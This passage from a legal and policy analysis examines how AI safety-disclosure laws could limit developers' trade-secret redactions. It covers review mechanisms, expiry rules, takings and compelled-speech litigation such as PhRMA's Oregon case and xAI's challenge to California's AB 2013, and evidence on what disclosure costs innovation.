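Hattingh's second proposal would give a similar job to state attorneys general:

1. The developer sends its redactions to the attorney general and justifies them.
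2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can respond and suggest another way to disclose what the public needs.
4. The developer's revised document is released.

Legislators could make the review of trade-secret claims compulsory or optional, or give it to an independent body. Hattingh notes that federal rules on hazardous chemicals also let members of the public petition for a challenge to a claim. California already has a comparable procedure for industrial sites that file risk management plans. Under Section 25538 of the state's Health and Safety Code, the agency reviews each trade-secret claim when it arrives and separates properly supported secrets from what the public may see.

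Hattingh considers the exception more important than the review because it would give developers early notice that they can't count on secrecy, which could matter if they later brought constitutional claims. But he accepts that the exception might change few redactions if nobody can contest them, a concern the fracking figures support.

His outline doesn't specify what happens if the attorney general never responds. Under TSCA, the information stays secret if EPA misses its deadline. That default is reasonable for technical details, because a mistaken publication can't be undone, but it is a bad way to handle information about whether a model crossed a danger threshold, since the model could be obsolete before anyone rules on the redaction. A drafter could require developers to publish the items on the "never" list immediately, so that only the other redactions wait for review.

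### Who has to prove what

A company claiming confidentiality under TSCA must state that it has protected the information and that no other federal law requires disclosure. It must also have a reasonable basis for believing that disclosure would substantially harm its competitive position and that others couldn't readily discover the information through reverse engineering. For most kinds of information, it must give supporting reasons. A company official must certify that everything it submits is true.

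EPA didn't always enforce these requirements. Denison found one public file in which a single blank page replaced an eight-page safety data sheet, and the agency had approved every claim in the submission. EDF reports that some companies redacted information without giving the required reasons, and that nearly all the reasons others gave were inadequate. An AI law should specify the consequence of breaking such requirements. For example, a redaction without a reason could lapse 14 days after the attorney general warns the developer.

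If EPA bans a chemical, TSCA also reverses the burden, presuming that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the company's interest in secrecy unless the company rebuts that presumption. The same presumption would suit a model that has crossed its developer's danger threshold or that the developer has withdrawn for safety reasons.

Washington State demands more from companies that want to keep government records closed. In 2018, its supreme court considered a request for reports that Lyft and Uber had given Seattle on where their passengers travelled. As Kilic recounts, the court held that even if the reports contained trade secrets, the city could withhold them only if disclosure "would clearly not be in the public interest" and would cause substantial and irreparable damage. Larkfield might meet that test for its grading program, but probably not for the fact that its model crossed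 the threshold.

### When protection ends

Since 2016, most confidentiality claims that companies have to justify under TSCA expire after ten years. EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires, and the company must request any extension at least 30 days before. If it misses that deadline, EPA may publish the information without further notice. Claims can be extended any number of times.

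Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that the first claims began to expire in June 2026. The advantage of expiry is that companies must act to keep their secrets, so those that no longer matter should lapse without an official having to find and challenge them. However, EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) explains that the agency must review every extension request, not just a sample, and that nothing becomes public if it falls behind. Companies can also reuse their original reasons for anything except a chemical's identity, so a company could defend a secret in 2026 with an argument it wrote in 2016. Steptoe reports that officials were "scrambling" to prepare and that companies complained about the work of tracking old claims.

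Ten years is much too long for most AI information. A ten-year period starting with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 would run until 2033. A period of one year after release might suit test scores, with extensions for details that still have competitive value. Expiry should not depend only on an event the developer controls, such as retiring a model, because the developer could postpone it.

A legislature could also require the developer to publish its full report on a later date, fixed in advance. This delay works well for a security flaw that the developer needs time to fix, or for plans about an unreleased product, but badly for warnings, because customers need them while deciding whether to use the model.

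### The biological-weapon test under four rules

In this example, Larkfield discloses as little as each rule allows, the delay lasts a year, and the test tasks stay out of every public document because they could help an attacker.

| Rule | Public and customers | State officials | Vetted researchers | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full redaction right | Larkfield withheld something about a biological test | Same as the public | Same as the public | Same as the public |
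| Public-interest exception | The model crossed the threshold; the basic design of the trial; how well the automated grading worked | The full text, if the attorney general reviews redactions | Same as the public | Same as the public |
| Tiered access | Little, unless reviewers must publish a finding | The full text | The scores, the method and the grading program, in confidence | Same as the public |
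| Delayed publication | Little at release; the scores and the grading program a year later | Same as the public | Same as the public | The grading program a year later |

Only the public-interest exception guarantees that customers learn about the crossed threshold before they choose the model. Larkfield and the attorney general could still disagree about whether to disclose the exact scores of 58 and 34. Larkfield could say that a gap of "more than 15 points" is enough to inform the public. The attorney general could reply that the 24-point gap is well above the threshold and that readers should know this.

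Tiered access is the best way to find out whether Larkfield's conclusion is correct. Researchers could run the grading program on sample plans and might find that it gives high marks to plans that wouldn't work. The attorney general could read the same file under the exception but might not have anyone able to test the program.

Delayed publication leaves customers without the warning for a year, then gives competitors a tool that took Larkfield eight months to develop. The delay would work better if it applied only to the scores.

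The rules can be combined, so that each applies to the information it suits. A bill could include clauses like these:

1. "For each catastrophic risk, the developer shall state whether it tested the model and whether the model exceeded the developer's threshold. The developer may not redact this statement as a trade secret."
2. "The developer shall send the attorney general the full text of each report, with a separate reason for each redaction."
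3. "The attorney general may share the full text with approved reviewers under a duty of confidence. The reviewers shall publish their conclusions without revealing trade secrets."
4. "After hearing the developer, the attorney general may order a narrower redaction. Any person may petition for such an order, and the attorney general shall answer within 60 days."
5. "A trade-secret redaction expires one year after the model's release unless the developer shows that the passage still has competitive value."

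Under these clauses, the public would learn at release that Larkfield's model had crossed the threshold, and would probably learn the scores a year later. Larkfield could keep the grading program secret for as long as it could justify doing so, and competitors would gain very little.

### Vague standards, small staffs and shorter reports

Developers could fairly object that nobody knows in advance what "reasonably inform the public" means. This is the uncertainty that Keller and Aplin expect from public-interest exceptions. A list of items that are never secret would remove much of this uncertainty, because the most important disclosures would not depend on the general standard. Published decisions can clarify the rest, but only if they include specific reasons. EPA explained 608 of its first approvals with the same sentence, from which other companies could learn nothing. Some uncertainty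 would remain, as Hattingh accepts, because nobody can list every important safety fact in advance.

Staffing is a more serious problem, but the number of claims should be manageable. If ten developers each published four reports a year with 20 redactions apiece, they would make 800 claims a year. EPA has decided an average of roughly 1,200 cases a year since 2016. An AI claim might take longer to assess, and a state would have to compete with developers for people who understand it. A small office could still review a random quarter of the claims, as TSCA allows for some information, and charge developers a fee to pay for the work.

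Leaving challenges to private groups would cost the state less, but few groups could afford them. Kilic describes a case in which Idaho refused to reveal how it calculated disabled people's care budgets, citing trade secrecy. The American Civil Liberties Union needed three experts and more than $40,000 to analyse the system, which turned out to be a set of spreadsheet formulas. Its lawyers and paralegals then worked 2,000 hours to reach a settlement.

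Colorado's experience shows that even a clear disclosure rule needs enforcement. *Oil & Gas Chemicals Still Secret in Colorado* (Horwitt 2025), a report for groups that campaign for disclosure, found chemical lists for only 439 of at least 1,114 wells covered by the law. Twenty of the 31 companies operating those wells had no lists on the state's website. The regulator published its first lists in September 2024, nine months late and shortly after one of the groups had filed a records request. Horwitt estimates that fines could exceed $37 million if the well operators were responsible for the missing lists. A spokesperson for the regulator told Colorado Politics (2025) that "there's more work to be done".

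The lists that did appear included chemicals, such as formaldehyde, that the industry's registry didn't show for the same sites. *Despite new law, Colorado oil and gas companies still get away*, a commentary in the Kiowa County Press, says the lists also revealed that companies were using chemicals the state had banned. Even a partly enforced rule can therefore expose problems, but an AI law should include a budget, a start date for publication and a penalty for each day a report is late.

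The hardest objection to answer is that developers would write shorter reports, since a ban on redaction doesn't apply to passages they never write. Horwitt suspects that something like this happened in Colorado, where operators seem to have reported their fracking chemicals but left out the ones they used for drilling. Hattingh argues that his exception wouldn't burden developers much, partly because they can choose what to include, but that freedom could also make the exception ineffective.

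Clause 1 of the draft requires a specific statement, so Larkfield couldn't avoid the question by shortening its report. It might skip the trial next time to avoid a bad result, but it would then have to publish the words "not tested", and customers and regulators could ask why.

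## Defending a disclosure law in US courts

A legislature that enacted the five draft clauses should expect Larkfield to sue before publishing anything. The company would probably make two constitutional claims. It would argue that the forced disclosure of its trade secrets was a taking under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. It would also argue that the state was forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Drug manufacturers have brought both claims against Oregon, and xAI has brought both against California. Oregon won on appeal, and the manufacturers then asked the Supreme Court to review the case. California won the first round, and xAI appealed.

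### The steps of a takings claim

The Fifth Amendment doesn't forbid takings. It requires "just compensation" for them, and it binds the states as well as the federal government.

A court begins by asking whether the information is property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property to the extent that state law recognises them. Larkfield's claim over the fact that its model crossed the danger threshold could therefore fail at this step, because that fact is a weak trade secret under American law. Larkfield might reply that the Constitution protects ordinary business secrets too. Appeals judges Lucy Koh and Bea give a detailed account of the law in the Oregon case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Koh, writing for the court, cites a 1987 decision that called confidential business information property,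 but that decision concerned a newspaper columnist's fraud, not a disclosure law.

If the information is property, the company will usually argue that it has suffered a total loss, because publication ends a trade secret. A regulation that leaves property with no economic use is a taking regardless of other factors. However, this rule comes from *Lucas* (1992), a case about building on beachfront land. The Supreme Court said there that owners of property other than land should know that new regulation might make it worthless.

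Where the total-loss rule doesn't apply, the court weighs three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), a dispute over an office tower above New York's Grand Central Terminal:

- Expectations: did the company reasonably rely on keeping the information secret when it invested?
- Economic impact: how much of the property's value does the regulation destroy?
- Character: does the government's action resemble a physical seizure, or is it a general rule that spreads burdens and benefits for the common good?

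Musser warns that courts have applied these factors to trade secrets too rarely for anyone to predict the results with confidence.

### Why Monsanto won for only some of its data

To sell a pesticide in the United States, Monsanto had to register it with the EPA and hand over confidential information, including health, safety and environmental data. It sued over the agency's power to disclose the data and to use them when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court gave different answers for three periods:

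| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the statute said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | The EPA could not disclose data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | The EPA could disclose health, safety and environmental data, even if they were trade secrets | No |

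The decisive difference was that the statute promised companies confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, and Monsanto could reasonably rely on that promise. Before 1972, the Court reasoned, a company in such a closely watched industry should have foreseen that the government might decide to publish its data. The Trade Secrets Act set criminal penalties for leaks but did not guarantee confidentiality. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for registration. It could sell the pesticide only abroad if it valued its secrets more than American sales.

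Congress excluded manufacturing and quality-control processes from the 1978 disclosure rule, so the law that survived in court made safety findings available to the public while protecting know-how. The draft clauses would do roughly the same for AI.

Tobacco companies had more success against a Massachusetts law that required them to disclose their ingredients. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, struck it down. According to Musser, no other court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One thought publishing a formula was a total loss of the property. The other would have limited the total-loss rule to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test anyway. The statute also gave the companies no way to claim compensation.

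The tobacco case shows the risk of requiring companies to disclose recipes. A cigarette formula is much more like Larkfield's grading program or its exact mixture of training data, which a competitor could use the next day, than like a one-sentence safety conclusion. The decision also doesn't bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois.

### Oregon's law on drug prices

Oregon's Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act of 2018 applies to drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment, if the price rose by 10 percent or more in a year. The manufacturer must report its costs, revenue and profit on the drug, the ten highest prices paid in other countries, and the factors behind the increase. The state posts the reports online but must leave out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure.

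By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, puts the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. When the appeals court ruled in August 2025, Oregon had disclosed none of the information they claimed as secret. Its lawyer had told the trial judge that the lawsuit was possibly part of the reason. A company can therefore benefit from a takings claim for years without winning it.

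In 2024, a federal judge in Oregon ruled for PhRMA. He held that each use of the public-interest exception would be a taking unless the state paid compensation at the same time, and that the reporting requirement violated the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed both rulings.

The appeals court accepted that PhRMA could sue before Oregon had published anything, since the state had not ruled out doing so. But because PhRMA had challenged the exception as a whole, it had to show that every possible disclosure would be a taking. Koh rejected the total-loss argument partly because *Monsanto* had used the *Penn Central* factors and partly because some disclosures would leave a secret with value. She then found that none of the three factors helped PhRMA.

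On expectations, she noted that governments have regulated drugs for more than a century. Oregon has had a public-interest exception for trade secrets in its public-records law since 1973 and in its trade-secret statute since 1987. She thought manufacturers were in the same position as Monsanto after 1978, because they knew the terms and chose to sell in the state.

PhRMA objected that permission to sell a legal product isn't a favour from the government. Koh admitted that *Horne* (2015) gave this argument some support, because the Supreme Court had refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a fair exchange for handing over 47 percent of the crop. But *Horne* involved the physical seizure of goods, and the Court had distinguished it from cases about disclosing a product's hazards. Koh concluded that drugs were more similar to pesticides than to raisins.

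On economic impact, Koh conceded that disclosing a single figure might completely destroy a trade secret. But a trade secret can also be a compilation, and Oregon might publish one part and leave the rest valuable. On the character of the government's action, she saw a general rule that required an official to find a public interest before disclosing anything, and she could not rule out cases where that interest would clearly outweigh the company's.

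Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on the speech claim, agreed that the takings claim failed, but on narrower grounds. He relied on Oregon's long-standing exception, which made it unreasonable to expect absolute secrecy there, and on PhRMA's decision to challenge the law as a whole. He did not endorse Koh's view that access to a regulated market is a benefit for which a company can be asked to risk its secrets.

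Larkfield would have better arguments than the drug manufacturers had. Governments have regulated frontier AI for only a few years, so a state might have no long-standing public-interest exception to cite. If the attorney general ordered Larkfield to publish its grading program, the company could also challenge that order alone, without having to prove anything about other disclosures, and its loss would be close to total. But Larkfield would have a weaker case for keeping the crossed threshold secret than the manufacturers had for their prices. Koh thought that expectations of secrecy might be particularly low for health and safety information.

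PhRMA took the case to the Supreme Court in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026) reports PhRMA's argument that publication would make the secrets worthless, and that a company shouldn't lose its right to bring a takings claim because it works in a regulated industry. The Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026) shows that xAI filed a brief in March supporting PhRMA.

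On June 22, the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case, leaving the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) explains that the Court makes such requests in only about a dozen cases each term, and quotes an estimate that it goes on to hear 70 to 75 percent of them. Morgan, who works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which sides with the manufacturers, compares the effect of Oregon's law to corporate espionage. That comparison is hard to justify because the state had disclosed none of more than 10,000 claimed secrets. Legal experts interviewed for *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) said a Supreme Court decision could affect far more than drug companies.

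### When a required report is compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent, but governments require companies to file tax returns, label food and report accidents. Courts reconcile this right with such requirements by reviewing some of them more strictly than others.

| Test | When a court uses it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Commercial speech, if the required facts are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception |
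| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Because states usually pass the first test and fail the third, the parties fight hardest over whether the speech is commercial. Under the narrow definition, commercial speech does no more than propose a sale, and few reports to a government agency do that.

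The Ninth Circuit used a broader definition in the Oregon case. It considered it enough that the reports gave buyers economic information about particular drugs on the market. The court didn't decide whether the lenient *Zauderer* test applied, because it thought the law also passed *Central Hudson*. Koh accepted that Oregon had a substantial interest in reducing information asymmetry between manufacturers and buyers. The state is itself a large buyer and spent more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on drugs for people in its Medicaid and children's health programmes. Oregon publishes the reports on its own website, so the companies remain free to tell customers whatever they like.

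The trial judge had faulted Oregon for lacking evidence that its law would lower drug prices. Koh replied that the legislature had promised only to inform buyers and help them negotiate, and that common sense was enough to show that publication would do this. If a state says it requires AI developers to publish test results "to prevent catastrophes", it may have to prove that publication prevents them. The state could much more easily show that the results help hospitals and other customers decide whether to use a model.

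Bea thought the state could probably require facts such as revenue and past prices, but not a company's reasons for raising a price. He wrote that a buyer of a Ford pickup wouldn't expect the dealer to reveal management's forecasts of taxes and competitors' prices. He would have applied strict scrutiny to that part of the law, and Oregon did not claim that part could survive it. While the appeal was pending, Oregon changed its regulations to make the written explanation voluntary, although the statute still required companies to report the factors behind a price increase.

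Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 show where an AI disclosure law could be vulnerable. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might harm children. The court applied strict scrutiny in both cases because the laws made companies give opinions on contested political issues. In *NetChoice*, it also held that a report to the government can be compelled speech even if it is confidential.

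Whether Larkfield's model scored above Larkfield's own threshold is a fact about a product, but whether the model is "a danger to society" is a matter of opinion, and a developer required to give that opinion would cite *NetChoice* against the law. A required assessment of catastrophic risk falls somewhere between fact and opinion. It involves judgment and prediction, but whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon is a more technical question than what counts as hate speech. Drafters can reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to disclose the test, the score and the threshold, and leaving any broader conclusion to readers.

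A court might not regard reports on models that a developer uses only internally as commercial speech, because there is no product on sale and no customer. Koh preferred to apply strict scrutiny only if a report forces a company to express a political or ideological view, which would avoid this problem. She noted that two other appeals courts had taken this approach, but she left the choice open because she found that Oregon would win either way.

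### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must state, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, how the developer collected the data, and whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since 2022. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* lists three exemptions, for certain models used in cybersecurity, aircraft operations and national defence. The law has no exemption for trade secrets. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law "modest on its face".

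xAI sued on December 29, 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that developers invest heavily in finding good data, that the data give them an advantage over competitors, and that California was taking this property without payment. xAI also claimed that the law was too vague and compelled it to speak. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement against it during the lawsuit, and so had to show that it would probably win.

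In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's bid to block California's AI training data transparency law. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he accepted that training data could be a trade secret in principle, but said xAI had not shown that its own datasets or methods were unusually sensitive. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* adds that xAI offered no proof of unique datasets, specific sizes or proprietary processes that disclosure would destroy. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge complaining of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

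A successful claim would have had to show that a specific requirement in the statute would reveal a specific secret. For example, a developer could swear that it had bought an archive of engineering manuals for $20 million, that no competitor knew the archive was for sale, and that the duty to list sources would reveal the purchase. A company might fear that such a statement would itself give the secret away, although courts can seal evidence, as the judge in *Bartz* did with Anthropic's data mixtures. xAI may also have been vague because a high-level summary wouldn't have revealed much.

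Bernal's second reason for rejecting the takings claim was that xAI could bring an inverse condemnation suit if California did take a secret. In such a suit, an owner asks a court to make the government pay for property it has already taken. The Fifth Amendment guarantees payment, so a company that can obtain it later has less reason to ask a court to block the law now. This remedy is unattractive to developers because payment can't restore a secret, and the company would have to prove what the secret had been worth.

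The speech claim also failed. Bernal held that AB 2013 passed the *Central Hudson* test, and agreed with California that the summaries could help users evaluate how developers train their models.

On appeal, xAI focused on disputing that supposed benefit. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argued in its May brief that California had asserted only "consumer curiosity". xAI said the lower court had acknowledged that this interest was insufficient but had speculated that California might prove a better one later. California answered in July that the facts help consumers choose between AI models, and called such disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In a brief supporting California, described in its *xAI v. Bonta*,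 the Knight Institute argues that transparency laws can break up developers' information monopolies.

The Oregon ruling helps California on the definition of commercial speech, since AB 2013 also requires facts about particular products that people can use or buy. xAI's argument about the state's interest is stronger. Koh agreed that curiosity alone is generally not enough, and Oregon had written a more practical purpose into the act itself. To establish a similar purpose, California has to show that a customer would act on the information. That seems plausible for a publisher who wants to avoid a model trained on pirated books, or a hospital worried about patients' records, but a very general summary might not include what either of them needs to know. AB 2013's benefit is harder to prove because the law requires so little detail, though that also protects it against the takings claim.

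xAI's takings claim could improve with better evidence, because the law reaches back to 2022. The company could say that it assembled some of its datasets before California required anyone to describe them. Unlike Monsanto, it had never submitted the information to a government in exchange for permission to sell.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's arguments on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. If the judges rule only that xAI's evidence was insufficient, other developers could bring the same claims with better evidence. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could also threaten the disclosure rules in SB 53. A ruling that struck down AB 2013 because California had justified the law only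 by curiosity would threaten SB 53 less, because SB 53's reports concern catastrophic risks.

### Writing a law that can survive

Musser advises legislators to avoid promising secrecy where disclosure is a condition of some benefit, provide a way to claim compensation, be ready to defend the law in court, and consider whether they need public disclosure at all.

The advice about promises follows directly from *Monsanto*. It also raises the question of whether having had the redaction rights in SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would strengthen developers' takings claims if a legislature later removed those rights.

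Developers probably could not win a takings claim over reports they write after the change. Monsanto had an express promise of secrecy from 1972 to 1978 and still lost its claim over the data it submitted later. Larkfield would know the new terms when it released its next model.

The claim is stronger for passages that developers have already redacted. Suppose the state ordered Larkfield to publish the full text of an old report. Larkfield could argue that it had written frankly because the statute allowed it to withhold its secrets. The state could answer that it had only permitted redactions and never promised they would last. No court has decided whether that distinction matters.

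The confidential summaries and incident reports that developers send to state officials would be the hardest documents to make public, because their statutory exemptions from public-records laws come close to the assurance of confidentiality that Monsanto received in 1972. A legislature that later wanted to publish such documents should keep existing submissions confidential and apply the new rule only to future ones.

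Redaction rights may also weaken a state's defense over time. Bea voted against PhRMA because Oregon had allowed disclosure in the public interest for decades. If a state instead lets developers redact every trade secret for ten years, they could cite that history as evidence that they reasonably expected confidentiality. This is a good reason to adopt early the kind of public-interest exception Hattingh proposes, even if officials seldom use it. A legislature that isn't ready to do so could at least add a sentence: "Nothing in this section promises that redacted information will remain confidential if the law changes." However, developers may tell the state less without a firm promise.

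Tying disclosure to a benefit is harder for AI than for pesticides. Monsanto needed a registration to sell its product, but Larkfield can release a model in the United States without a licence, so a state that demands its secrets isn't obviously giving it anything in return. The Ninth Circuit counted access to a highly regulated market as a benefit, but the market for AI models may not be regulated enough to qualify. A legislature could create a licence, or offer something developers want, such as state contracts or protection from certain lawsuits.

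Some scholars object that even a real benefit wouldn't be enough. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government sometimes can't make people give up a constitutional right to get a benefit it could have refused them. On this view, a state that couldn't take Larkfield's grading program without paying also couldn't make the company surrender it to get a licence. Other scholars think a takings claim fails whenever the statute never promised secrecy. *Monsanto* supports them on safety data, but Musser considers the question unsettled. A condition is easier to defend if it relates closely to the danger, as a duty to disclose safety test results does. A condition that demanded source code in exchange for a tax break would look more like a forced sale.

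Optional benefits also have the practical drawback that developers can turn them down, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

Providing for compensation helps protect a disclosure law from being struck down. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a system in which pesticide companies first went to arbitration over the value of their data and could go to court only as a last resort. Musser thinks a similar procedure would make a court unlikely to strike down a whole AI law, and less likely to second-guess the amount an arbitrator awards. Bernal was satisfied that developers could sue for compensation under existing law, but what happened to the Massachusetts tobacco statute shows the risk of leaving compensation out of the law.

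Under the draft clauses, an arbitrator would have little to put a price on except perhaps Larkfield's exact scores, which might be worth a modest sum. If legislators wanted to publish the grading program itself, they would probably have to pay roughly what competitors would have paid for it.

A state sued over its disclosure law could also rely on exceptions to the duty to pay compensation. Governments don't always owe compensation for property they take in an emergency, and states have traditionally had more freedom to limit property rights to protect public health. Musser thinks these principles arguably cover requiring frontier developers to share information about their safety testing. The argument is stronger for a report on a model that has just crossed a danger threshold than for a routine annual report, but no court has accepted it for either.

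Musser's remaining suggestion is to regulate what a model does and ask for less disclosure. A state could forbid the release of any model that gives novices more than a specified amount of help on a standard biological test, and let an approved laboratory run the test in confidence. Larkfield would publish nothing about its methods, so it would have little basis for a takings or speech claim. Customers would know that any model on the market had passed. But officials would still need to see developers' evidence in confidence to choose the test and set the limit well.

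## Estimating what narrower secrecy rules would cost

A disclosure law that survives in court can still do more harm than good. Developers might invest less if competitors could read their secrets, and attackers might learn something useful. The extent of these harms depends on how much a narrower secrecy rule would reveal. It would probably reveal less than the information gap suggests, because developers withhold a lot of information that no law stops them from publishing.

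### How much disclosure varies under the same law

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies, with an average of about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. All three have their headquarters in the United States, so the same federal trade-secret law protects them and can't explain the 81-point gap.

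Companies differed most on the 34 questions about how they built their models, including the training data and computing power they used. IBM earned every point, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and Midjourney and the French developer Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that "organizational choice is a core factor" in these differences.

That choice is easier for some companies than for others. IBM estimates that the model it submitted cost about $10 million to build, and it sells mainly to businesses that want to know what they are buying. It probably had little technical lead to lose. The developers whose models seem to have used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. IBM's score is therefore good evidence that the law permits much more openness, but weak evidence that OpenAI could be as open and lose as little.

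Changes in disclosure within a company are better evidence that disclosure is a choice. In 2024, the index team began asking companies to submit their own reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, though no court or legislature had ordered them to. Some later stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. According to the project's summary page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 to 30 percent in a year.

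The average score also fell from 58 to 41, but the two averages aren't comparable because 55 of the 100 questions were new and the team had made others stricter. The index can't measure how much NDAs hide, because the team generally awards the point if a company explains that a contract prevents it from answering.

More recent evidence covers only the leading companies. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audited whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish what outsiders need to judge the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first standard release document from any developer to state how much reading the reasoning improves this monitoring. SB 53 doesn't specifically require that figure, so OpenAI's competitors can leave it out without claiming it as a trade secret.

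### What a secrecy rule can't change

Nobody has measured how much of the information gap comes from the law, but the causes can be sorted by whether a narrower rule would affect them.

| Cause | Example | Effect of narrowing trade-secret protection |
|---|---|---|
| Right to redact | Larkfield's blacked-out trial | Large, because a duty to publish already exists |
| Confidentiality contracts | An evaluator's NDA | Small, unless the rule also overrides contracts |
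| No duty to publish | The computing power used to train GPT-4 | None until a legislature creates a duty |
| Security | An unpatched flaw | Small, because developers can redact it on other grounds |
| Tacit skill | An engineer's sense that a training run is failing | None |
| Computing power | A cluster of chips that a competitor can't afford | None |

Tacit skill and computing power also reduce what developers lose from disclosure. A competitor that reads how Larkfield trained its model still needs the chips to repeat the training and staff who can tell when it is going wrong. Publishing the method would remove only part of Larkfield's lead and might leave most of it intact.

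### Would companies invest less in research?

A company that expects competitors to use its discoveries immediately has less reason to fund research. In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) tested whether secrecy law affects research spending by studying American companies between 1979 and 1998, while states were adopting the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times. He linked the act to 3.2 percent more research spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1 percent more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. He found no significant change among makers of soap or industrial machinery.

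The figure for computers is probably the best guide for AI. If repealing the whole act had the opposite effect, a developer that spent $1 billion a year on research would cut that spending by about $30 million. A rule that only stopped developers from redacting certain safety findings should have a much smaller effect, since it would leave nearly all of their protection in place. But AI developers may rely on secrecy more than computer makers did in the 1980s, because patents and copyright protect so little of what they make, so the estimate could be too low for a law that exposed training methods.

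Stronger secrecy can also hold research back. Some states let employers block an employee's move to a competitor if the employee would "inevitably disclose" trade secrets there. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, compared inventors in those states with inventors elsewhere and found that the stronger protection reduced innovation. They measured innovation by patents, but companies may patent less when secrecy becomes more attractive, even if they invent just as much. *Secrecy and Patents* links the Uniform Trade Secrets Act to 38.6 percent fewer patents. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that patenting fell disproportionately for processes, and their simulations suggest that the lost disclosures could substantially reduce later inventions.

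Training methods are processes too, so secrecy probably has this drawback in AI. It may be small in practice, because the leading developers that rely most on secrecy file few patents anyway.

The best evidence on forced disclosure comes from a change in patent law. Before November 29, 2000, an American patent application stayed secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Congress then required publication 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change in a letter to the Senate, warning that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of new inventions.

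They appear to have been wrong about the overall effect. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American applications with European applications for the same inventions, which Europe had always published after 18 months. Any change that affected only the American half of a pair was probably due to the new rule. In the working-paper version, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) report these results from 316,563 American applications and a separate analysis of companies' spending:

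- Later patents cited the American applications 14.7 percent more over the following ten years, and did so sooner.
- Very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies wasted less effort on duplicate research.
- Companies that the rule affected more raised their research spending. A company whose applications became public about 16 months sooner than another's spent about 4 percent more.

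An average can hide losses at the companies that have the most to reveal. In *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, Kim and Valentine (2021) studied the same law and found that innovation rose at companies whose competitors revealed more but fell at companies whose own information reached competitors. The leading AI company would more often be in the second group.

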